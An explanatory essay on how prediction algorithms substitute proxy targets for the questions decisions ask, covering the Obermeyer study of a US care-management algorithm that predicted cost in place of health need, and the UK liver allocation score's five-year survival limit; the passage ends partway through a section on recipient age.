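# When algorithms answer an easier question than the one a decision asks

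## Decisions, predictions and the choice of a target

Question substitution means using the answer to one question as if it answered another, harder one. For example, a parent choosing between two schools wants to know where the child would learn more. Nobody publishes that, but newspapers publish exam results, so the parent picks the school with the higher results. Even if the results are correct, they depend heavily on which pupils each school admitted, and the parent still has to decide what a good education is.

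Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies can make the same substitution on a larger scale when they use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a place on a treatment programme or a donated organ. An algorithm that learns from past records needs something in those records to predict. But the decision often depends on a value judgment, such as who most needs help, which no database records. The designers choose something the database does record, and this causes problems when someone treats the prediction as an answer to the original question.

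### Substitution in human judgment

Psychologists studied the human version first. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) calls it attribute substitution. A person who has to judge one attribute instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more easily. In his Nobel lecture (2002), Kahneman gives the example of someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year, who may in effect report how readily a quick break-up comes to mind.

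The lecture describes a 1988 study in which Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers had almost no correlation. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, as if the students were now answering the happiness question by reporting on their love lives.

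Another experiment used a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., a tidy and rather mechanical young man. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The researchers had written the sketch so that he resembled students in the smaller fields, and they told the second group that it was based on dubious personality tests. Statistically, the second group should therefore have favoured the larger fields, but its rankings correlated at 0.97 with the first group's.

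Kahneman thinks it unlikely that the respondents interpreted the question differently, since educated people do not think that probability and similarity are the same thing. He grants that this may happen in some cases, but he thinks these respondents understand the question and "simply fail to notice" that they have answered a different one. Those who do notice adjust the answer or drop it.

The parallel with algorithms holds up to a point. In both cases the hard question has no ready answer, a related quantity is available, and people treat the answer to the easier question as an answer to the hard one. But an algorithm predicts whatever its designers told it to predict, and anyone with access to the specification can check what that is. If anyone fails to notice the substitution, it is the designers or the people who use the output. A person may also catch the mistake on the next judgment,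 whereas a deployed model applies the same substitution to everyone until somebody changes it.

The word "target" also refers to different things in the two fields. For Kahneman, the target attribute is the hard thing the person was supposed to judge. In machine learning, the target is the recorded variable the model predicts, which is usually the easy thing.

### From a decision to a prediction

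Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for the work of choosing that variable. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task, as when a bank that cares about creditworthiness predicts the chance of a missed loan payment. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use the example of an employer who wants to hire good sales staff. The version below adds a few invented details.

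1. The intended question is the one the decision should settle: whom should we hire?
2. The construct is the quality people have in mind when they ask it, here being a good employee. No record contains it.
3. The target is the recorded variable that the designers choose to predict, say an employee's sales in the first year. The value for one person is that person's label.
4. The score is the number the trained model gives to each new applicant, in this case predicted sales. Where the target is something bad, such as illness or default, people usually speak of a risk score.
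5. The cut-off divides the applicants, for instance into the top ten and the rest.
6. The action is what the employer then does, such as inviting the top ten to an interview.

Sales figures are a proxy target, meaning one that stands in for a construct it only partly matches. Any target for something unobservable will be a proxy, so using one is not in itself a mistake. The substitution happens when a manager reads a list of predicted sales as a list of good employees.

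Passi and Barocas saw a target being chosen, which outsiders rarely do, because one of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads". The staff first defined a good lead as one that brought a dealer business, then as one a dealer would finance. But few dealers told the company whom they had financed. The team had a rough credit-score range for about a tenth of the leads, and market wisdom held that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The task became predicting who had a score above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies".

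Each step was sensible, but together they changed the question. Had the company predicted dealers' decisions, it would have sent nearly every lead to whichever dealer was most likely to say yes. With the credit-score target, someone scoring below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas decline to say which version is fairer. Predicting dealers' decisions gives more people a chance at a loan but reproduces any prejudices the dealers already have, while the credit-score target might lead dealers to consider people they would have passed over. The team never debated which was fairer. The choice depended mostly on the available data and the cost of buying more, and the company eventually halted the project because the models could barely separate people close to the cut-off. Kahneman describes individuals replacing a question without noticing, and organisations can do something similar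 when they choose each step deliberately but nobody decides on the overall change.

Other teams have made similar choices. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found them making do with whatever data they had. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes. They started with heart disease, found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was more closely tied to the biomarkers in the dataset. The aim was to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about the switch in a clinical tool. Several interviewees set a firm minimum for predictive performance but were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. This is understandable, since validity has to be argued for, whereas performance comes as a single number, but it means that a target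 can be chosen because it is predictable. One team did give up on a model for coeliac disease after a member realised that the training data covered only patients who already looked ill to a doctor.

### What a test of accuracy measures

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for what decision-makers care about and Y for the recorded proxy. Let X be the information about a person that goes into the model. The score R(X) is then the model's estimate of E[Y | X], the average value of Y among people with that information. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone goes into hospital, the score is an estimated probability. In the simplest policy, an organisation acts whenever R(X) exceeds a cut-off t. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, find this policy very common.

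Y* appears nowhere in this procedure. Nor does it appear in the usual test, in which developers hold back some records, predict Y for them and compare the predictions with the recorded values. If Y* and Y are on the same scale, the distance between what the decision needs and what the model supplies splits into two parts:

E[Y* | X] − R(X) = (E[Y* | X] − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − R(X))

The second bracket is prediction error, which developers can estimate from the held-back records and reduce with more data or a better method. The first bracket is the gap between what was meant to be measured and what was recorded. This gap remains in full even when the model has no prediction error, and testing cannot reveal it because the held-back records contain only Y. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same faulty process has labelled both the training data and the test data, there is no way to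 tell when the model is wrong.

Calibration has the same limit. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, overall or in each group being compared. A risk score of 20% is calibrated for men and women if about 20% of each group who receive it go on to have the recorded outcome. This check also uses Y as the outcome, so a score can be calibrated for Y in every group and still be badly off for Y* in one of them.

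Guerdan and colleagues therefore divide the work between two models. A measurement model links Y* to Y, often through an unstated assumption that they are equal, and a prediction model estimates Y from X. Held-back data can test only the prediction model. Supporting the measurement model requires assessing construct validity, the degree to which a measure or prediction captures its intended construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree and that assessing it takes critical reasoning. Accuracy on Y is valuable once there are good grounds for thinking that Y tracks Y*.

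### Three ways the question can change

The simplest way for an algorithm to answer a different question from the one a decision asks is for its data to mismeasure what the decision depends on. Courts in the United States use scores presented as a defendant's risk of committing another crime, but one widely used score predicts a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach note, some crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are false. If such errors were random, they would mostly make the predictions less precise. Label bias is a greater worry. It is systematic error in the recorded target, and it is often larger for some groups than for others. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of the heights people report on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, and a model trained on those figures would reproduce the exaggeration. The best-known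 case of label bias is the use of the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care in US programmes for patients with complex illness.

The question also changes when a score predicts an outcome but the decision depends on a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome compared with not intervening. Liu and colleagues contrast deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The first decision requires only a forecast of rain, because an umbrella doesn't influence the weather and its effect in the rain is already known. For the second, a doctor needs to know how the patient would fare both with and without the drug. If Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it, the doctor wants to know Y(1) − Y(0). No record contains that difference, because each patient either took the drug or did not. A risk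 score, however accurate, estimates only something close to Y(0). Ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit only under particular conditions.

Finally, a target can settle a question of value, or leave one out, without anybody having argued for the result. Passi and Barocas discuss US universities that use predictions to decide how to spend their financial aid. In an example they quote from a 2005 magazine article, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover one poor student's full tuition, and splits it among four wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. The university may have measured everything correctly, and it has estimated a treatment effect, the effect of a discount on an applicant's decision to enrol. But the choice of target has also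 fixed the purpose of financial aid. With a different target, such as the most diverse class that reaches a certain graduation rate, the university would have given the money to other people.

Choosing a medical target settles similar questions less visibly. Someone has to decide how many years of a patient's future count, and whether a given gain matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly, as values, because those the system will affect most find such debates harder to follow in mathematical form. Better data can show what would be lost under each position, but it will not end the debate.

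### Three patients and one place

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A clinic has one open place on a programme in which a nurse visits a patient at home every week for a year, and three patients could take it. Ada sees several specialists and will soon have an expensive knee operation. Ben has advanced heart failure and many other health problems, and a hospital team already monitors him closely. Cora has diabetes, lives alone and often misses her insulin.

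| | Predicted cost next year | Chronic conditions | Risk of emergency admission without the visits | Risk with the visits | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $30,000 | 2 | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Ben | $12,000 | 6 | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Cora | $8,000 | 3 | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

If the clinic ranks by predicted cost, Ada gets the place. If it ranks by illness, measured by either the number of conditions or the risk of an emergency, Ben gets it. If it ranks by expected benefit, Cora gets it. We assume every figure in the table is correct, so better predictions would not make the three rankings agree.

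Whether a ranking is mistaken depends on what the clinic wanted to know. If it wanted to find the sickest patient but ranked patients by cost, it measured illness badly. If it wanted to prevent as many emergencies as possible but ranked patients by illness, it confused a patient's risk with how much help would reduce that risk. But the clinic might look at the whole table and still choose Ben because it believes the worst-off patient has the strongest claim. That choice values each point of reduced risk for Ben at more than six times a point for Cora (25 / 4 = 6.25), a weight some people would accept and others would not. The ranking by benefit also depends on the time horizon. If Ada also had early kidney disease that the nurse could help to slow, the gain would hardly show over one year but might exceed Cora's over ten.

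### Proxy features and Goodhart's law

The word "proxy" has another common use in debates about algorithms, and the two are easy to confuse. A proxy feature is an input that stands in for a trait such as race or sex. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, gives as examples a zip code, which correlates with race in the United States, and attendance at Wellesley, a women's college. She distinguishes the proxy P, the protected trait S it may stand in for, and the target T that the system predicts. The debate over proxy features is about P and S, while question substitution is about whether T was the right thing to predict.

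Either problem can occur without the other. In one of Hellman's cases, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its model picks up membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, because members are more likely to make a claim. The insurer wants to predict claims and the model does so, which means the target matches the question, yet the input looks very much like a way round the law. The clinic example doesn't mention race or sex, but ranking by cost still sends the nurse to the wrong patient if the aim was to prioritise illness. Deleting inputs would not help there. Even for discrimination, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) reports that few researchers favour simply withholding the sensitive trait from the model.

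Goodhart's law is the other closely related idea. Its usual wording, which Neth repeats in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. "Target" here means a goal that people pursue. Neth's example is an academic department that tries to maximise its number of publications. At first its research improves. Then, as time runs short, its members start to publish variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

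A small model in the same paper shows the mechanism. True value is the sum of two goods, x and y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and the planner can measure only x. Suppose the planner starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6. Maximizing x means giving up all of y, and the total falls to about 4.25. But if the planner starts with 2 units of each, the same policy raises the total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

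In all these cases, the damage comes from pursuing the measure, which changes how people behave or where resources go. A substituted target, by contrast, misleads even if nobody games it. Ada did not run up bills to win the place, and her doctors did not order tests with the programme in mind. The cost ranking put her first on the day the clinic adopted it. A rule against padding bills would keep the cost figures accurate, but it would not move Ada from the top of the list.

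## Health costs in place of health needs in US care programmes

Many US hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complex illness. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, more frequent access to a primary care doctor and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive and places are limited, so health systems rely on commercial algorithms to choose which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

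Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms in US care programmes. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's output. This team also had the algorithm's input data, its exact target, and medical records showing how ill the patients turned out to be. The algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

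### How the hospital selected patients

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. All the patients were on risk-based contracts, under which a hospital gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White without another race or ethnicity. Their average age was about 51. Roughly seven in ten had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Most patients contributed more than one year of data, so there were about 100,000 yearly scores.

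Each year the selection worked like this:

1. The algorithm took in a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers had deliberately left out race.
2. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This prediction was the risk score.
3. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment.
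4. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

Health systems want to give programme places to the patients who will benefit most, which is a question about a treatment effect. They make the question easier by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. The developers then use cost as a proxy for need, and most of the study tests whether cost can serve that purpose.

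### Equal costs and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the score's calibration by race against two outcomes. The first was spending, for which the score was well calibrated. At the median score, later spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested for racial bias using spending, the algorithm's own target, would have found very little.

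The other outcome was illness, which the team measured by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital identified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients were typically sicker than White patients with the same score.

A count of conditions treats mild and severe diabetes alike and includes only what a doctor has diagnosed, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, the researchers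 estimate that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

The programme could have distorted these comparisons. If it quickly made high-scoring patients healthier, their later test results would understate how ill they had been when the hospital chose them. The team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### Why an accurate cost prediction understates need

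Sicker patients generally get more care, so cost and illness are closely correlated. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs averaged $1,801 less per year. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

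As a simplified example, suppose a White patient with H chronic conditions costs a + bH dollars a year, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs a + bH − d. A Black patient with the same cost as a White patient then has d / b more conditions. If d is $1,801, the figure from the study, and b, the cost of one more condition, is $3,000, a figure assumed for illustration, the difference is 0.6 conditions. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would produce this difference at every score. Leaving race out of the inputs would not remove it, because it comes from using cost as the target.

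Average spending alone does not reveal the problem. Black patients in the sample cost about 12% more than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. But they were much sicker, with 58% more chronic conditions, an average of 1.9 against 1.2.

All these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations from earlier research. Poorer patients find it harder to use the care they are insured for, because of transport, work or childcare, and race correlates with income. Race may also affect care more directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patients and doctors. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their study does not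 show how much each explanation contributes, but both affect the score in the same way, because care that a patient never received adds nothing to the spending record.

### The simulation behind the 46.5% figure

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the researchers compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the White and Black patients at the margin were equally ill. The number of places stayed the same, so for every 1,000 patients above the cut-off, 288 White patients would lose their place to Black patients.

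The simulation's result depends on treating the number of chronic conditions as a patient's whole need, so someone with five mild conditions can replace someone with four grave ones. It also depends on how ill patients turned out to be, which the hospital could not have known when selecting them. The swaps go in only one direction, so a very sick White patient just below the cut-off never replaces a healthier patient above it, and the final list differs from the one the hospital would get by ranking everyone by illness.

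The 46.5% figure is best read as a measure of the gap at the cut-off, rather than a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The same paper has better evidence for such a forecast from models the team trained themselves, which produced smaller but still large changes.

### Three targets, three lists

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained them on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

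The table shows what each model captured in the top 3% of its own ranking. For example, the patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending in the test data.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
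| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict, and the authors describe the results as notably similar. That is fair for avoidable costs, where the cost model and the conditions model are half a percentage point apart, but a little generous for the other outcomes. The conditions model's top group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness than the cost model's, and about a quarter less of the spending. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more than any of the accuracy figures, with the Black share nearly doubling when the team replaced total cost with chronic conditions as the prediction target.

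If three targets give similar accuracy, a developer will naturally choose the one with the cleanest data. Here that would have meant choosing total cost without noticing that the choice also largely determined which patients would get help.

### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors and administrators, as well as the score, influenced who joined. Only 1.3% of the yearly records belonged to enrolled patients, compared with the 3% that scored above the automatic cut-off. Doctors might have corrected the problem if they could see that some patients were sicker than their scores suggested.

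Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing the real enrolments with four simulated rules that filled the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
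| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The most useful comparison is with the random rule, which keeps the real enrolment rate at each level of the score but removes any judgment about individual patients. Under this rule, 18.3% of enrolled patients would be Black, compared with 19.2% in reality. Doctors therefore corrected at most a small part of the disparity. A model that predicted chronic conditions would have corrected far more, even if it could only choose among patients with similar scores.

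The patients who enrolled were also no sicker than a random draw, judging by their share of chronic conditions. This doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly, because the simulations leave out eligibility rules, such as the exclusion of nursing home residents, and anything a doctor might know about whether a patient would take part. Doctors may have looked for patients the programme could help, as the hospital had asked, and a count of conditions wouldn't show whether they succeeded. But a hospital could not have relied on doctors to undo the effect of the target.

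### The case for predicting cost

The developers had reasons to use cost. These programmes aim partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly offer the most room for savings. Cost is also well measured, and insurers already have the figures, in dollars, for everyone they cover, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer himself calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has".

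Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. A company that chose a different target would have looked worse on the measure its customers used to compare products.

The algorithm predicts well which patients will be expensive, and it treats the two groups almost equally in doing so. An insurer could use it to set next year's budget with few problems. Using the same number to decide which hospital patients need a nurse is a problem.

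Saving money is a weaker defence than it first appears, because total cost includes many expenses that the programme cannot prevent. Ada, the invented patient, would have her expensive knee operation with or without a weekly visit. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. It raises some other costs, such as spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cares only about savings should therefore want to find avoidable costs.

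On that measure, the retraining experiment gives little reason to prefer total cost as the target. The top group selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable spending and was 21.0% Black, compared with 18.7% and 14.1% for the model trained on total cost. Even the chronic conditions model's top group accounted for almost as much avoidable spending as the total cost model's. At this hospital, at least, the programme could have switched targets with little or no loss in the avoidable spending it captured.

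### Illness is still a proxy

Predicting illness instead of cost brings the target closer to what the hospital wanted to know. But as Obermeyer and colleagues say, the real problem is to find the patients who will benefit most, and ranking patients by illness solves it only if benefit rises with need.

It may be roughly true across a whole population that sicker people gain more from a care programme, since healthy people have little to gain. This is less obvious among the very sick, who compete for the places. In the invented clinic, Ben was sicker than Cora but had far less to gain from the visits. The study cannot show which of the three models would have prevented the most harm, because it compares how ill the selected patients were, not how much the programme helped them.

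Illness counts are also an imperfect measure, because a condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, despite being sicker. If some of their illness went undiagnosed, the true gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would be larger than the one the team found. A model trained on recorded conditions would then have some of the same bias as the cost model, though probably less. The laboratory results are somewhat reassuring because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although someone still has to order the test.

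Total cost is still a poor measure of health need. The evidence that it misses illness, and misses more of it in Black patients, holds even if illness is not the perfect target.

### The repair with the manufacturer

The original study looked at only one hospital. After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

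The researchers and the company then kept the patients, inputs and training process the same but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without any special fairness technique. The researchers conclude that label bias is fixable if developers put enough effort into the labels, which requires knowledge of both medicine and statistics.

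A large improvement was to be expected, because the new index included health and the company measured the index's success by counting chronic conditions. The 84% figure shows that the algorithm ranked Black and White patients more consistently by illness, but not that anyone's health improved or that the remaining gap is harmless. Because the index still included cost, the company could get most of the improvement without abandoning the financial aim.

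When the paper came out, this was still an experiment and had not yet changed the product. The researchers had begun an unpaid collaboration with the company to build a better measure of health. They hoped to include it in a future version and that other manufacturers would follow. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Obermeyer told the magazine that he wanted developers to run basic audits before a product reached patients.

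### US rules on clinical decision tools

Federal rules on bias in these tools came several years later. In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, says the rule includes a general ban on discriminating through such tools, in force from 1 May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* says the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, including tools that assess a patient's health or eligibility for care. A score that helps to fill places on a care programme would seem to be covered.

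Under the rule, hospitals and insurers that use the tools must make reasonable efforts to find out where they are using them, as the American College of Radiology notes in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. But by spring 2025 HHS was reorganising and had taken down some of its compliance guidance, and the College could no longer tell how the department meant to enforce the rule.

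A hospital can only check a tool if it knows something about how the developers built it, and another federal requirement helped with that. From January 2025, developers of certified health record software had to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool they supplied with it, and had to apply risk management to the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health technology blog, lists some of the attributes, including who paid for the tool, its intended use, the data used to train it and how its developers validated it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency responsible, told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that this information could help them comply with the rule on discrimination.

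ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It originally proposed eliminating 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final version, issued in October 2026, cuts only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still drops the source attributes and the duty to manage risk, effective 28 December 2026.

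According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other rules already deal with safety and discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the information was mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The case of the cost algorithm supports their point. A doctor treating a patient has little use for a description of training data, but a purchasing committee that learned the developers had tested a "health needs" score against spending could have asked whether spending and health needs were the same. From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract.

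KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes another change in 2026, a final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The Education Department made the same change in July and will now treat such policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

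A test of intent would be hard to apply to the cost algorithm. Its developers left race out of the inputs and chose the same target as the rest of their industry, and the manufacturer helped look for a fix after learning of the problem. All the evidence against the algorithm was about its effects. The 2024 rule on decision tools is separate from the Title VI rule, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken that protection too.

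## Five-year survival in place of life-years gained in UK liver allocation

The algorithm in the US care programmes did not estimate benefit, although the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Since March 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults waiting for a non-urgent transplant by an estimate of benefit. This Transplant Benefit Score is how much longer a patient could expect to live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues described the scheme as the first they knew of to offer organs by predicted benefit.

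NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, states two aims on its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, which are to gain more life-years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score estimates how much a transplant would help each patient, rather than how ill the patient is. But it counts only the first five years, which helps to put older patients ahead of younger ones who may have decades to gain.

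### How a liver reaches a patient

Before 2018, each transplant centre received the livers donated in its own zone and chose among its patients mainly by need. Doctors could measure need with UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that UKELD's developers derived the score from the survival of patients on the UK waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, describes how this changed. A working group formed in 2013 had to find the system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. Survival counted from that day includes patients who die waiting. In November 2014 the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

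Allen and colleagues describe the simulation behind the choice. The team built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received each liver under either model alone or both together, for patients whose data had not been used to build the models. The combined score performed best when they compared deaths on the list and years of life.

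For a liver from an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, the process now works like this:

1. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by several small priority groups, such as people who need a heart or lung as well.
2. If none of them takes the liver, a computer chooses at random between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The other list is for people with less common reasons for a transplant, such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.
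3. On the main list, the computer leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and applies rules on blood groups.
4. It calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.
5. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the transplant team declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

Livers from donors who have died after their heart stopped follow another route. They go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself.

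The score is therefore decisive in only some cases. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Of these, 2,389 resulted from named offers from the main list, a figure that excludes the first wave of Covid-19, when the usual rules did not apply.

### The formula and its five-year limit

The policy defines a patient's score as their expected "utility" minus their predicted "need". Utility is how long the patient is expected to survive after a transplant with this particular liver, and need is how long they are expected to survive without a transplant. Subtracting need therefore gives higher scores to patients who have less time without a transplant.

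To calculate an expected survival time, statisticians use a survival curve S(t), which gives the probability that a patient is still alive t days from now. The area under the curve up to a horizon L is the average number of those L days that the patient will be alive. Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, write the benefit of a transplant as the difference between two such areas:

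benefit = ∫₀ᴸ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀ᴸ S₀(t) dt

S₁ is the curve with the transplant and S₀ the curve without it. In the UK score, L is five years, or about 1,826 days, so no patient can score more than that. Suppose a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100% on the day of the transplant to 85% five years later. The area under that curve is about 4.6 years. The score is the same whether the patient then lives for another year or another 40.

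In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers, who chose five years because "data were readily available" for that length of follow-up but not for longer periods. The reason is understandable, but nobody had decided that a patient's sixth year matters less than the fifth. The policy lists all 22 inputs, including the patient's age, but does not mention the five-year limit.

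An invented example shows how much the limit can matter. A younger patient would live another 30 years on average with a transplant and 3 without one. An older patient would live another 15 years on average with a transplant and 1 without. For simplicity, the example assumes that each patient's yearly risk of death is constant. A patient whose average survival is m years would then live an average of m(1 − e^(−L/m)) years within the first L years.

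| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 5.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 | 11.6 years | 10.0 years |
| No limit | 27 years | 14 years |

The younger patient would gain almost twice as many years of life from a transplant but ranks second under a five-year limit. The limit cuts this patient's survival advantage after a transplant from 15 years to about four months. It cuts the survival advantage without a transplant, which lowers the score, only from two years to about 17 months. A ten-year limit would not change the order, because the younger patient ranks first only when the limit exceeds 13 years.

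### Scores for older and younger patients

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, tested how age affects the real score. They calculated scores by combining representative synthetic data with the ages and blood results of 1,808 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. All 1,808 had chronic liver disease severe enough for the waiting list.

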